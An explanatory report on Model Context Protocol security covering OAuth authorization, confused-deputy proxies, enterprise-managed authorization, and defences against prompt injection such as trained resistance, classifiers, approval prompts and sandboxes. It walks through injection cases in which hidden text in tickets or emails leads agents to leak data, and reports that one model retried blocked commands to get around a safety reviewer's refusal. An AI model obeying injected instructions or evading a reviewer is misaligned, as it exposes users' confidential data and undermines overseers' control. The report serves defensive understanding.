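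The same release leaves more to developers in other ways. Because it removes sessions, a server that needs to keep information between requests must give the client a reference to it, such as a shopping basket number. AAIF, the foundation that hosts MCP, warns that this "puts more responsibility on tool authors", since a carelessly designed reference could give whoever holds it far too much power. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* reports that companies have 12 months to prepare for the new version, so the old version's weaknesses may persist until mid-2027. The maintainers plan their next release for 30 March 2027, and according to Model Context Protocol, any proposal not ready by then will wait for a later one.

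## How is an outside agent given access through MCP, and what can that access not prevent?

An outside agent can't read a company's data until someone gives it access. Suppose Joan wants a reporting agent from another supplier to write a monthly summary of freezer faults. The agent would read the company's tickets through the MCP server that the ticket system's supplier runs. Under standard MCP authorization, Joan approves that connection herself. Under a newer arrangement, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an administrator approves it for her. Either way, the agent gets an access token, which the ticket server checks on every request. These checks can establish who connected and what they may do, but not whether Joan wanted a particular request.

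### Standard authorization, step by step

MCP builds on OAuth, the standard behind the web pages where you choose whether to let one application use your account at another. The process involves the MCP client in Joan's agent, the ticket system's MCP server, and an authorization server, which signs users in and issues access tokens. The ticket supplier can run the authorization server itself or use another company's.

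Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the sequence for a remote server. For Joan's agent, it would go roughly like this:

1. The client contacts the ticket server without a token. The server refuses the request and tells the client where to find its authorization server.
2. The client identifies itself to the authorization server. Its maker may have registered it in advance, or it can point to a web address where the maker describes it.
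3. The client opens Joan's browser at the authorization server, where she signs in and sees which agent is asking for access.
4. If she agrees, the authorization server sends a temporary code back through her browser, and the client exchanges the code for an access token.
5. The client sends the token with every request. Each time, the ticket server checks that the token is valid, is meant for this server and covers the action.

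The client must also create a secret at the start and reveal it only when it exchanges the code, so anyone who intercepts the code can't use it without the secret. This technique is called PKCE, and a client must refuse to continue if the authorization server doesn't support it.

The ticket server should tell the client which scopes a request needs, so that an agent that only writes summaries requests only read access. If the agent later tries to close a ticket, the server should refuse and name the missing scope. The client can then send Joan back to approve wider access, which is called step-up authorization. This way, she doesn't have to grant every right at the start in case the agent needs it later.

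Someone who steals a token can use it much as the agent would. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore recommends short-lived access tokens. Many clients also hold a refresh token, which gets them a new access token without another sign-in. This spares Joan a daily approval page, but it also means the connection can last after an access token expires.

### Why a token should work at only one server

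The client must specify which MCP server the token is for, both when it sends Joan to the approval page and when it collects the token. The authorization server can then mark the token as valid only for that server. An MCP server must reject any token meant for another service.

Suppose Joan has also connected a calendar tool, whose supplier holds a token for her appointments. If the ticket server accepted any genuine token with Joan's name on it, the calendar supplier, or a thief who broke into its systems, could use that token to read the customers' fault reports in her tickets, even though she had only approved access to her appointments.

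Some authorization servers cannot mark a token as meant for a particular MCP server. The client must still name the MCP server, and the MCP server must find another way to verify that a token is meant for it.

The Model Context Protocol specification also forbids an MCP server from passing on the token it receives. If the ticket server needs delivery dates from a shipping company, it must get a separate token from the shipping company's authorization server.

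Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for this rule. The shipping company might assume that the ticket server had already checked the token when nobody had. Its logs might show the wrong program as the source of the request, which would make an incident harder to investigate. A thief with a stolen token could also take data out through a server that forwards tokens unchecked.

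### How a shared proxy becomes a confused deputy

Some MCP servers are proxies, which pass requests on to another service and hold no data of their own. Suppose Joan's IT department connects to the customer database through a proxy to the database supplier's service. Several agents use the proxy, but the database service treats them all as one application.

When Joan first connects her workplace assistant through the proxy, the database service prompts her to approve the proxy and may save her answer. If another agent later requests access through the same proxy, the service may not prompt her again because she has already approved the proxy. If that agent belongs to an attacker, the proxy could become a confused deputy, giving the agent access that Joan meant only for her assistant.

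As a remedy, the proxy must get Joan's consent separately for each client before it contacts the database service. According to Model Context Protocol, it must keep a record of the clients each user has approved. Its approval page must name the client, list the rights the client is requesting at the database service and show where the proxy will send the resulting access token.

This resembles Hardy's remedy for the compiler. It should work well here because each client has its own identifier, which the proxy can look up in a list.

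The rule still depends on the proxy's developer. Joan can't tell from the outside whether a proxy keeps such a list, so a company that buys a proxy has to ask the supplier or test it.

### What the July 2026 specification changed

Several changes in the July release affect who can access a company's data. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) points out that MCP authorization may span several systems and organizations, and the first change addresses a resulting risk.

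An agent connected to many MCP servers may deal with many authorization servers, and one of them could be hostile. In a mix-up attack, the hostile server tries to get the client to send it a code or token that an honest server issued. The Model Context Protocol maintainers consider these attacks more common in MCP because a single client typically uses many servers. PKCE doesn't prevent them, because the client would send its secret to the hostile server.

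Before opening Joan's browser, the client must now record which authorization server should respond. Authorization servers should include their identifier in the response, and the client must compare it with the recorded one before using the authorization code. If the two differ, even by a trailing slash, the client must stop.

This check doesn't protect legitimate authorization servers that leave their names out of their responses. The client must reject a response with no name only if the server has declared that it always includes one. Otherwise, the client continues without the check. The maintainers expect a later version to require servers to include their names.

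Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also clarifies the rules for the credentials a client uses to identify itself to an authorization server. The client must store them under the name of the authorization server that issued them and must not use them with any other. If the ticket system moves to a new authorization server, the agent has to register again. These rules presumably stop a hostile authorization server from collecting credentials that work elsewhere.

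Without sessions, each server has to protect its state handles, which are references it gives out to keep track of earlier requests. The model receives a handle in a tool's result and supplies it again in later calls.

Suppose Joan's agent asks the ticket server to prepare a large export and receives the handle 1042. If the server gives an export to any user who supplies its handle, Piet could try nearby numbers and collect his colleagues' exports. He would need his own valid token, but the server would be checking only that he was a user, not that the export was his.

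The maintainers say a server must not treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. It should store each handle with the user's identity, taken from the verified token, and reject the handle if anyone else presents it. Handles should also be random, and they can expire.

The ownership check matters more than the randomness because the handle now sits in the model's context. The maintainers see this as an advantage, since the model can pass a handle from one tool to another. But hostile text that gets an agent to reveal its context could also expose the handle, however hard it is to guess. If the server checks ownership, a stolen handle is useless without Joan's token.

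The Model Context Protocol maintainers removed a feature that let a client ask a server for a list of its long-running tasks. Their reason was that a server can't safely limit that list to the right tasks without sessions.

The release also requires the client to state the operation and the tool's name in the outer part of each remote request, and the server to reject the request if the contents don't match. According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, a gateway between agents and servers can use this information to authorize requests without opening them. Joan's company could use such a gateway to allow "search tickets" and block "close ticket", even if the token allowed both.

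### When the company approves the connection

Under standard authorization, if 500 employees each need 12 MCP servers, they have to get through 6,000 approval pages. The company's security team may never see those decisions. Employees can also connect a personal account to a work tool, which makes it easier for company data to leave the company.

Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional MCP extension that became stable in June 2026, makes the company's identity provider responsible for access decisions. MCP's maintainers report that repeated consent prompts were among the biggest difficulties for companies using the protocol, and argue that the effort of responding to them pushes people towards fragile workarounds.

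Under this extension, an administrator first approves the ticket server for certain groups, such as staff who handle hospital accounts. When Joan signs in to her agent through the identity provider, the client requests access to the ticket system on her behalf. The identity provider checks the administrator's rules and issues a signed assertion, a short statement that identifies Joan, the client and the service it is for. The assertion can also list scopes, possibly fewer than the client requested.

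The client then exchanges the assertion for an access token at the ticket system's authorization server. That server must check that the assertion is addressed to it and names the client that presented it. The agent then sends the token with each request, as in standard authorization.

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) defines the format of this assertion. As of its May 2026 revision, it was still a working draft for an internet standard. Under the draft, the receiving service makes the final decision and can refuse an assertion or grant less access than the assertion specifies, so the ticket supplier doesn't have to give the agent everything that Joan's company has approved.

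The two arrangements differ mainly in the following ways:

| | Standard authorization | Enterprise-Managed Authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Each employee, for each server | An administrator, though the service can still refuse |
| What the employee sees | A sign-in and approval page for each server | One company sign-in, after which approved servers connect |
| How access ends | Someone withdraws it at each service | An administrator withdraws it centrally, but existing tokens may last until they expire |
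| What the company can look up | Whatever each service records | The identity provider's record of access decisions for every server |

Under standard authorization, closing Piet's company account when he leaves for the rival firm may not end his agent's access to the ticket system. The connection isn't visible to the identity provider, and the agent could hold a refresh token that the ticket supplier still accepts. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, offboarding an employee under this arrangement means revoking access at every service individually.

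With central control, the administrator closes one account and the identity provider stops issuing assertions for Piet, but his agent may still hold a working access token. In the examples in a March 2026 revision of the draft by Parecki and colleagues, the assertion lasts five minutes and the access token lasts 24 hours. If Piet's agent got its token at 9:00 and the company closed his account at 9:10, the agent could keep reading tickets until 9:00 the next morning unless the ticket system revoked the token sooner. A cautious supplier could issue access tokens that last an hour instead.

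The draft recommends that services not issue refresh tokens in this arrangement. Once the access token expires, the agent has to go back to the identity provider, which checks the rules again. The extension can therefore limit how long a forgotten connection lasts, even if it doesn't end access at once.

The identity provider's record can show when Joan's agent received access to the ticket system. The agent's later requests go directly to the ticket server, so the record presumably doesn't show which tickets the agent read.

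At launch, Okta was the only supported identity provider. Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's programming tool Visual Studio Code supported the extension. Asana, Atlassian, Figma and several other suppliers supported it on their servers, and Slack was still adding support. A company with a different identity provider or an unsupported server would have had to keep using standard authorization for at least some connections.

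### Slack's three approval stages

Slack already combines administrator and employee approval for the MCP servers that Slackbot calls. This process does not cover outside agents that read Slack, but the same questions about who approves what apply to them.

The developer first registers the server's address as part of a Slack app. An administrator then reviews the app and sees the web domains of the MCP servers it would use. No server is available until the administrator approves it. Each employee then connects their own account, usually through an OAuth sign-in with PKCE, and Slack stores the resulting token. Administrators can revoke these tokens centrally.

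Slack lets Slackbot connect to a company's internal servers without a separate sign-in. Slackbot's request includes the user's identity and Slack's signature. The server verifies the signature and matches the user to an account in its own system.

Slack treats an MCP server as a feature of an ordinary Slack app, so companies can use the review process they already have. Slack argues that there is "no new trust model to evaluate", which seems fair for deciding who may connect. The argument is less convincing for what happens after connection, because an MCP server, unlike an ordinary app, supplies text that tells a language model how to use its tools.

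In Slack, an app needs new approval if it adds a server on a different domain. Slack mentions no such requirement when a tool description changes on a domain the administrator has already approved. In Microsoft's account, the finance department's approved server changed only its tool's description, so the department might have had the same problem in Slack unless another control caught the change.

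### Missing authorization and broad scopes

These rules apply only to servers that use them. Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol specification, and even a remote server that supports it only "should" follow the standard process. The NSA found that, in practice, many implementations leave out authentication. A company can require authorization by refusing to connect to servers without it.

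The specification advises local servers not to use this process and to take their credentials from the computer they run on instead. A program that can read those credentials may be able to use them without anyone seeing an approval page.

Many tokens also allow more than the agent needs. If the ticket server doesn't specify which scopes a first request needs, the client asks for every scope the server advertises. The server is supposed to advertise only a minimal set, but according to the maintainers, common mistakes include publishing every possible scope and using scopes that cover everything at once.

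Suppose the ticket system has ten scopes, and Joan's agent needs only the one for reading tickets. A carelessly configured server could lead the agent to request all ten, including the ones for deleting tickets and changing user accounts. Anyone who stole the token could then use all ten. Withdrawing the token would also interrupt everything else the agent did with it, so the company might hesitate to withdraw it.

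The maintainers defend the fallback because a general-purpose client doesn't know what each scope means in a ticket system. Model Context Protocol therefore leaves the authorization server and the user to settle the right permissions on the approval page. This puts a lot of trust in that page, but the same guidance warns that users abandon requests with too many scopes, and other users probably approve them without reading.

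Even a narrow scope can cover a lot of data. A scope for reading tickets could allow Joan's agent to read every ticket she can open, even though the monthly summary needs only those about faults. Narrow scopes are most useful for separating kinds of action, such as reading and deleting. The ticket system still has to check what Joan may see, and the maintainers consider it a mistake to rely on the token's scopes alone.

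### Losing the employee's approval page

Central approval removes one chance for Joan to refuse access. She might have noticed an agent she didn't recognize, or wondered why a reporting tool needed permission to delete tickets. Parecki and colleagues state that their method grants access "without a direct user-approval step" at the service's authorization server.

The maintainers reply that employees shouldn't need to understand the authorization details of every server their company uses. They still consider individual approval ideal for consumers, who are deciding about their own data. Okta replies in the Model Context Protocol announcement that the extension gives security teams strict control and employees a smoother experience. Okta sells identity software, and Aaron Parecki, who speaks for the company in the announcement, also helped write the draft standard.

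Their argument is reasonable for company data, because the tickets belong to Joan's employer and an administrator who reviews a server once will probably check it more carefully than an employee facing the last of 12 approval pages. The page can also mislead her. If an agent runs on her laptop, a different program there may be able to use the agent's name, and according to the guidance, this is hard to detect.

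But a mistake in central approval affects more people. If one employee in ten would have connected a bad server, individual approval exposes 50 people in a company of 500, while an administrator who approves it for everyone exposes all 500 at their next sign-in. The extension lets administrators reduce this risk by limiting each server to the groups that need it.

Automatic connection could also leave each agent with more servers than its user would have chosen. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, an attacker who controlled one server succeeded more often when more servers were connected. Joan might have connected only the ticket system and the customer database, but central approval could connect her agent to a dozen servers. Whether this makes an attack more likely depends on how many of those servers the agent loads when she asks a question.

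The March revision of the draft recommends the central method only for clients that can keep a credential secret, which generally rules out programs that run entirely on a user's device. Parecki and colleagues advise sending users of other clients to an ordinary approval page, where each user approves access individually. An identity provider can also require a stronger sign-in before it issues an assertion, but verifying Joan's identity doesn't confirm what she wants the agent to do.

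### A valid token and a false request

Suppose Joan's reporting agent has passed every check in this section. Its token is genuine, recent and meant for the ticket server, and it lets the agent read and reply to tickets. A customer has hidden instructions in a fault report, and the agent follows them. It looks up another hospital's tickets and copies their contents into its reply to the customer.

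The ticket server receives two authorized requests, because Joan is allowed to read the other hospital's tickets and to reply to customers. The requests would look the same if she had asked for both, so the server has no basis for refusing them. Its log would record them as Joan's or her agent's.

Practical DevSecOps' *What is a Confused Deputy Attack in MCP?* goes further and claims that an MCP server can't identify who triggered a call. This is too strong when each user has their own token, because the server can then identify Joan's account. The page, from a company that sells security training, is right that the server can't distinguish the user's instructions from injected text, as in the GitHub demonstration.

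Better token protection doesn't solve this. The draft by Parecki and colleagues lets a client tie a token to a secret key, so a thief who copies the token can't use it. In this example, though, the right agent is using the right token on its own computer, so it would pass the extra check too.

Identity providers propose limiting what the agent can do. In the March revision, Parecki and colleagues describe an AI agent whose actions "are constrained by the user's identity, role, and permissions". This would keep Joan's agent away from the payroll, but it wouldn't protect the other hospital's tickets, because reading them is part of Joan's job.

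Narrow scopes would help more in this case, because an agent with a read-only token couldn't have sent the reply through the ticket system. Step-up authorization might also have alerted Joan, because a request for permission to reply would have seemed odd while she was waiting for a summary. Under central approval she might not see that request, since the identity provider could grant the extra scope automatically if the administrator's rules allowed it. Some applications also ask for approval of individual actions, which is a separate control from authorization.

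A token also couldn't reliably show whether Joan or a ticket had prompted the request, because the misled agent would have to supply that information.

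## How well do trained resistance, filters and user approval work?

The ticket server couldn't refuse the misled agent's requests, because they looked exactly like requests Joan might have made. Defenses against such an attack have to work before the agent sends the requests. Developers train the model to ignore hostile instructions in the material it retrieves, screen its inputs and outputs with separate programs called classifiers, and have the application ask the user before it acts. Models released in the second half of 2026 resist injected text far better than those from the start of the year, but some attacks still succeed in most published tests.

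### Training a model to resist

A model has to follow some of the instructions in emails. If Joan asks her assistant to do what Carrow Hospital wants in its last message, the assistant should act on the hospital's request for a new delivery date but not on a hidden line asking for another hospital's price list. Training therefore has to teach the model to judge whether an action serves what the user asked for, a judgment no programmer can write down as an exact rule.

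Developers need many example attacks to train models to resist them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model of the same name, trained to attack other models. GPT-Red writes hostile text that the target model encounters during an ordinary task, and GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. OpenAI uses these attacks to train new models to resist while still finishing the task. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against the older model GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers.

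The training seems to work. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in mid-2026, obeyed 3.77% of the injected instructions in OpenAI's test, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published in September with that model's successor, gives a resistance rate of 99.79%. The remaining 0.21% of attacks succeeded, about one-eighteenth of the earlier rate.

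More capable models aren't always more resistant to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse than the less capable models in its family, Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%). *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, released shortly after Astra, resisted only 97.13% of indirect attacks. If the tests were the same, an attack was about 14 times as likely to work on GPT-6 Sol as on Astra. A company buying an assistant "powered by GPT-6" would therefore want to know which model it uses.

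OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train Astra and to test it, so a high score on these tests may partly show that the model has learned to recognize GPT-Red's style of attack. In its tests of jailbreaks, where users try to get a model to break its own safety rules, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. OpenAI doesn't mention this precaution in its description of the injection test.

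### Success rates by setting

Joan's assistant mostly searches messages and calls tools, so tests of tool use are more relevant to her company than tests of browsing or coding. OpenAI used to publish a separate test for connectors, the links between a model and outside services. GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 on it against known attacks, according to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security. OpenAI dropped the test for Astra because recent models had "saturated" it, meaning their scores were too close to perfect to be usefully compared. Astra's system card therefore has no separate figure for the setting closest to Joan's.

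The best outside test in the card comes from Gray Swan, a company that develops attacks for testing AI systems and runs public contests in which people try to mislead agents. Developers take these contests seriously, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the US and British government institutes that test AI models helped write a paper on one of them (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). For Astra, Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its contests in early 2026 and estimated how often at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario. The rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan tested Astra with its safeguards turned on, so the improvement may not be due to training alone. The test also combines tool use with coding and computer use, in which a model operates a screen, mouse and keyboard.

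GPT-5.6 Sol therefore has three very different results: essentially no successful attacks on connectors, 3.77% in OpenAI's own test and 27.0% in Gray Swan's. All three are valid, but the tests differed. The first used attacks that were already known, the second counted single attempts by an automated attacker, and the third gave the attacker 15 tries.

Anthropic's published results include separate tests of computer use, browsing and coding. The notes *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarize Anthropic's April 2026 system card, which covers Claude Mythos Preview and two earlier models. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, reports the coding result from the June system card for Claude Fable 5.

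| Setting | Model | What the test counted | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors, known attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks | About 0% |
| Outside content of various kinds | GPT-5.6 Sol | Single attempts | 3.77% |
| Outside content of various kinds | GPT-6 Sol | Single attempts | 2.87% |
| Outside content of various kinds | GPT-6 Astra | Single attempts | 0.21% |
| Tool use, coding and computer use together | GPT-5.6 Sol | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% |
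| Tool use, coding and computer use together | GPT-6 Astra | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Computer use | Claude Opus 4.6 | Single attempts | 17.8–20.0% |
| Computer use | Claude Mythos Preview | Single attempts | 0.39–0.43% |
| Browsing, no added safeguards | Claude Mythos Preview | 148 cases | 0.68% |
| Coding | Claude Fable 5 | Attacks that adapt, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |

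The rows can't be used to rank the suppliers, because the attacks and counting methods differ. Gray Swan's benchmark could in principle allow a comparison. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a Gray Swan benchmark, but that was three months before Astra came out, and the two companies may have used different versions of the test.

The risk implied by the 0.41% coding figure depends heavily on what was counted. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of 200 attempts worked, Fable 5 is very hard to mislead. If it is the share of individual attempts that worked, and each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed in about 56% of scenarios.

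### Screening with classifiers

A classifier, often a smaller model, can check text entering or leaving the main model. It could check the stranger's email before the email reaches the context of Joan's assistant. It could also check the assistant's answer or pending tool call for signs that something has gone wrong. A supplier can update a classifier within days of learning about a new attack, without retraining the main model.

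Anthropic's browser tests show that added safeguards can greatly reduce successful attacks on older models. In 148 test cases, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 119 times (80.41%) without the safeguards and 11 times (7.43%) with them. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, successes fell from 82 to 6. The safeguards made little difference for Mythos Preview because only one attack worked without them, and none worked with them. The safeguards probably include classifiers, though the summary doesn't separate the effect of classifiers from that of other measures.

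Slack describes similar layers around Slackbot, including real-time filters for harmful inputs, special handling of web addresses that the AI writes, and checks on the format of its output. It gives no success rates for these filters, so customers can't tell how much protection they add.

False alarms limit how strict an input classifier can be. Suppose the assistant at Joan's company reads 100,000 passages a day, ten of them hostile. A classifier that catches nine of those but wrongly flags one harmless passage in 200 would block about 500 harmless passages a day along with the nine hostile ones. Some of the 500 would be real emails from hospitals, and Joan would get worse answers without knowing why. The supplier could make the classifier less sensitive, but then it would miss more attacks.

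Combining defences also helps less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. If a classifier misses 10% of hostile passages and the model follows the instructions in 1% of them, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.1% should get through both. But a passage that reads like an ordinary business request may get past both for the same reason. In EchoLeak, a classifier was one of four safeguards that failed together. Published defences have generally performed worse when testers adapted their attacks to them.

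### What happens when attackers keep trying

A low success rate can still be a high risk if attackers can easily make many attempts. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt works. If attempts are independent, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
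| 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's test) | 32% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's test) | 2% | 19% | 65% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the stranger who emails all 500 employees at Joan's company is almost certain to succeed at least once. At 0.1%, the chance is still about 40%. Keeping it below 1% would require a success rate of about one in 50,000 per attempt. The table's figures are for emails that each reach the model once. An email counts as an attempt each time the search retrieves it, so one retrieved for 20 different questions counts as 20 attempts, and one never retrieved counts as none.

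Real attempts, however, are not independent. If the stranger sends everyone the same text and Joan's assistant resists it, her colleagues' assistants, which run the same model, probably will too. The 500 emails are then closer to one attempt than to 500, so the chance of at least one success is lower than the formula gives. But if the text works, it may work on dozens of employees' assistants the same morning.

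Gray Swan's result for Astra, an 8.5% chance of success within 15 attempts, is compatible with a wide range of success rates over more attempts. If every attempt in every scenario has an independent chance of about 0.6%, at least one of 500 attempts would succeed 95% of the time. If instead attacks always succeed within 15 attempts in 8.5% of scenarios and never succeed in the rest, 500 attempts would still succeed only 8.5% of the time. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but exactly where can't be determined from the published average.

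Attackers also learn, which raises the risk. A stranger who can buy the same assistant can privately test a thousand versions of an email and send Joan only the best one, so the company would see a single attempt. VentureBeat reports a test by the security firm Promptfoo in which the success rate of jailbreaks against GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could continue over several turns. Jailbreaks are a different kind of attack, and someone who emails Joan usually gets no reply from her assistant to learn from, but the stranger could learn from the replies of their own copy. But a supplier that notices an attack can block it for all its customers, so later attempts may have almost no chance.

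The public contest LLMail-Inject gives an idea of how persistent attackers can be. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), from Microsoft and other institutions, built a simulated email assistant and invited participants to send it hostile emails. To win a round, a participant had to make the assistant send a message its user had not requested. The hostile email also had to get past the round's defence and, in some rounds, be selected by a search that chose which emails the model read.

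The defences included marking untrusted text so the model could recognize it, a classifier, a second model used as a judge, and a detector that checked the model's internal state for signs that its task had changed. Some rounds combined all of these. The contest drew 208,095 different submissions from 839 participants, or about 250 each. An attacker seeking contract terms might try harder, and software can now write variations of an attack. The assistant ran on two small models from 2024, so the contest is better evidence about attackers than about how well a current product would resist them.

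### Asking the user first

An application can also show Joan what the assistant is about to do and wait for her approval. The advantage over the other defences is that Joan knows what she asked for. If she wanted a summary of last month's faults and the approval request is for an email to an address she has never seen, she has good reason to refuse.

Joan can judge such a prompt only if it shows the recipient and the full message, and some MCP clients make these details hard to see. Even a complete prompt doesn't help much when the action looks normal. She can't tell from "search tickets: Carrow Hospital" whether the search came from her question or from an instruction in a customer's ticket. An application also shows a prompt only for what its developers treat as an action. In EchoLeak, the data left through an image that loaded automatically, so there would have been nothing to approve.

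Habit is probably the bigger problem. Suppose Joan's assistant makes 200 tool calls a day and asks her to approve each one, and one call in 10,000 is hostile. On average, she would approve about 10,000 harmless calls over 50 days before seeing the first hostile one. By then she would probably no longer be reading the requests carefully, and she might well have chosen "always allow", the habit that Invariant Labs described.

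Older research on web browsers supports this, though it also suggests that people don't approve everything. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections and a third of Firefox's. They clicked through no more than about a quarter of either browser's warnings about malicious sites. Warnings about insecure connections were often false alarms, which may have taught people to dismiss them. The gap between the two browsers suggests that a warning's design also affects how often people click through it.

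OpenAI has measured the effect of user confirmation in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, project management and sales software. Ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions made the tasks difficult, but the tests did not include injection attacks. The model followed a policy that required it to stop and ask the user before some actions, such as making a purchase or sending certain messages.

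| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorized transactions by four-fifths but its data leaks by only about a third. It made no real difference to Astra's data leaks. This may be because a purchase is easy to recognize as needing permission, while sharing the wrong file looks like ordinary work. If so, confirmation is least effective against data leaks, the harm that most worries a company with confidential contracts.

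Approval is also more secure when the application, rather than the model, decides when to ask for it. OpenAI's policy is an instruction to the model, and hostile text that misleads the model might also cause it to treat Joan's approval as already given. If the application enforces the approval prompt in its own software, the model can't skip it. Slack promises this kind of control for Slackbot's write and delete tools and describes the friction as deliberate, though an employee who has the option to choose "always allow" can remove it.

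A second model can take over some of these decisions. In OpenAI's programming tool Codex, Auto-review checks certain commands and blocks those it considers unsafe. Such a reviewer doesn't get tired, but it works only if the agent accepts its decisions. When OpenAI tested how agents respond to a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying nearly the same command, and Astra never did. The test didn't measure how often the reviewer approves harmful commands, and hostile text that reaches both models could mislead both.

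Since each prompt makes Joan a little less likely to read the next one, companies should save prompts for actions that are hard to undo or that send something outside the company. For Joan's assistant, these would include emailing a new recipient, deleting a ticket, making a payment or giving someone access to a file. That might be five prompts a day instead of 200. The assistant could run routine searches without asking, because Joan has little basis for judging them. It could then read confidential files on a stranger's instructions, so the prompt Joan sees before it sends anything outside has to show exactly what it will send.

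### Can prompt injection be eliminated?

The two AI companies and the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) don't expect a complete fix soon. The NCSC is the most pessimistic of the three, warning that the problem may never be fully mitigated.

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. According to Lang (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks*, the company described the problem in March 2026 as a form of social engineering, in which outsiders deceive employees, and not merely as a matter of filtering inputs. Lang also reports that OpenAI admitted sophisticated attempts succeed about half the time. That rate is so far above the company's other results that it probably describes a particular attack, not attacks in general.

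Anthropic likewise wrote in November 2025 that no browser agent is immune to prompt injection and that even a 1% attack success rate is a meaningful risk. Attacks on its models have since succeeded less than 1% of the time in several tests, but it hasn't declared the problem solved.

The comparison with scams is useful because companies already plan for employees being deceived, for example by limiting how much one employee can pay out without a second signature. But a scammer has to deceive each employee separately, while a text that misleads one copy of a model may mislead every copy. An assistant can also read and send far more in a minute than an employee can.

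Testing can't settle the question either. Mythos Preview with safeguards resisted all 148 browser attacks, but a model that fails one time in 50 would still resist 148 independent attacks about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below one in 50,000, testers would need to run about 150,000 attacks and see none succeed, and an attacker could still find one they hadn't tried.

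## Can isolation limit the damage when an assistant is misled?

No test can show that a model will always resist hostile text, so a company has to plan for cases where it fails. Isolation limits what a misled assistant can read, change or send. Ordinary software around the model enforces these limits, so they still apply when the model follows the wrong instruction. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* offers designers the rule of thumb that anything an agent can do for its user, it can also do by mistake or because of an attacker's text.

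### Closing the ways out

A company can start by controlling where data may go. The NSA recommends routing all of an MCP system's outbound connections through data loss prevention software or a filtering proxy, a program that forwards requests only to approved addresses. At Joan's company, the approved list might contain only the ticket system and the customer database. If a stranger's email led her assistant to try to contact an unknown website, the proxy would block the request.

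A proxy can filter only the traffic that passes through it. Joan's company can put one in front of the MCP servers it runs, but a cloud assistant makes many requests from its supplier's machines. In one of the ReLeak attacks, Microsoft's servers sent the data out, so it would not have passed through a proxy in Joan's office.

Read-only modes remove the tools that change or send things. Slack activated only read-only tools in the first release of Slackbot's MCP client. A read-only assistant can't close a hospital's fault report, but it can still leak data, because a web search sends the query to whoever runs the search engine. Microsoft therefore suggests always allowing read-only tools that stay inside a closed system, but allowing those that reach the open web only if everything in the request is already public. This rule is reliable only if the label supplied with each tool is accurate.

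### Running tools in a sandbox

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a program can use only the files and connections that its operator allows. The NSA advises companies to treat every tool run as potentially high-risk and to isolate each tool with the operating system's security features. In a sandbox, the fake Postmark server could not have read the other files on a user's computer, but it would still have received every email the assistant gave it to send.

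As that example suggests, a sandbox does little to stop an assistant from misusing the functions it is allowed to use. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, note that if a sandbox permits outgoing mail, a misled assistant can send confidential data in a plausible email. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, found that sandboxing an agent that analyses company databases stops many attacks without making it less useful, but data can still leave in the agent's answers and charts.

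Sandboxes can also be faulty. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) reports that the sandbox around Microsoft 365 Copilot's code interpreter failed to contain code, which put the user's Microsoft 365 data within reach. The flaw, CVE-2026-32193, has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes how a network block failed in the sandbox of Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for carrying out tasks across Microsoft 365. Attackers could reach Outlook mail, SharePoint files, plugin data and chat history. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft had mitigated it by 19 August.

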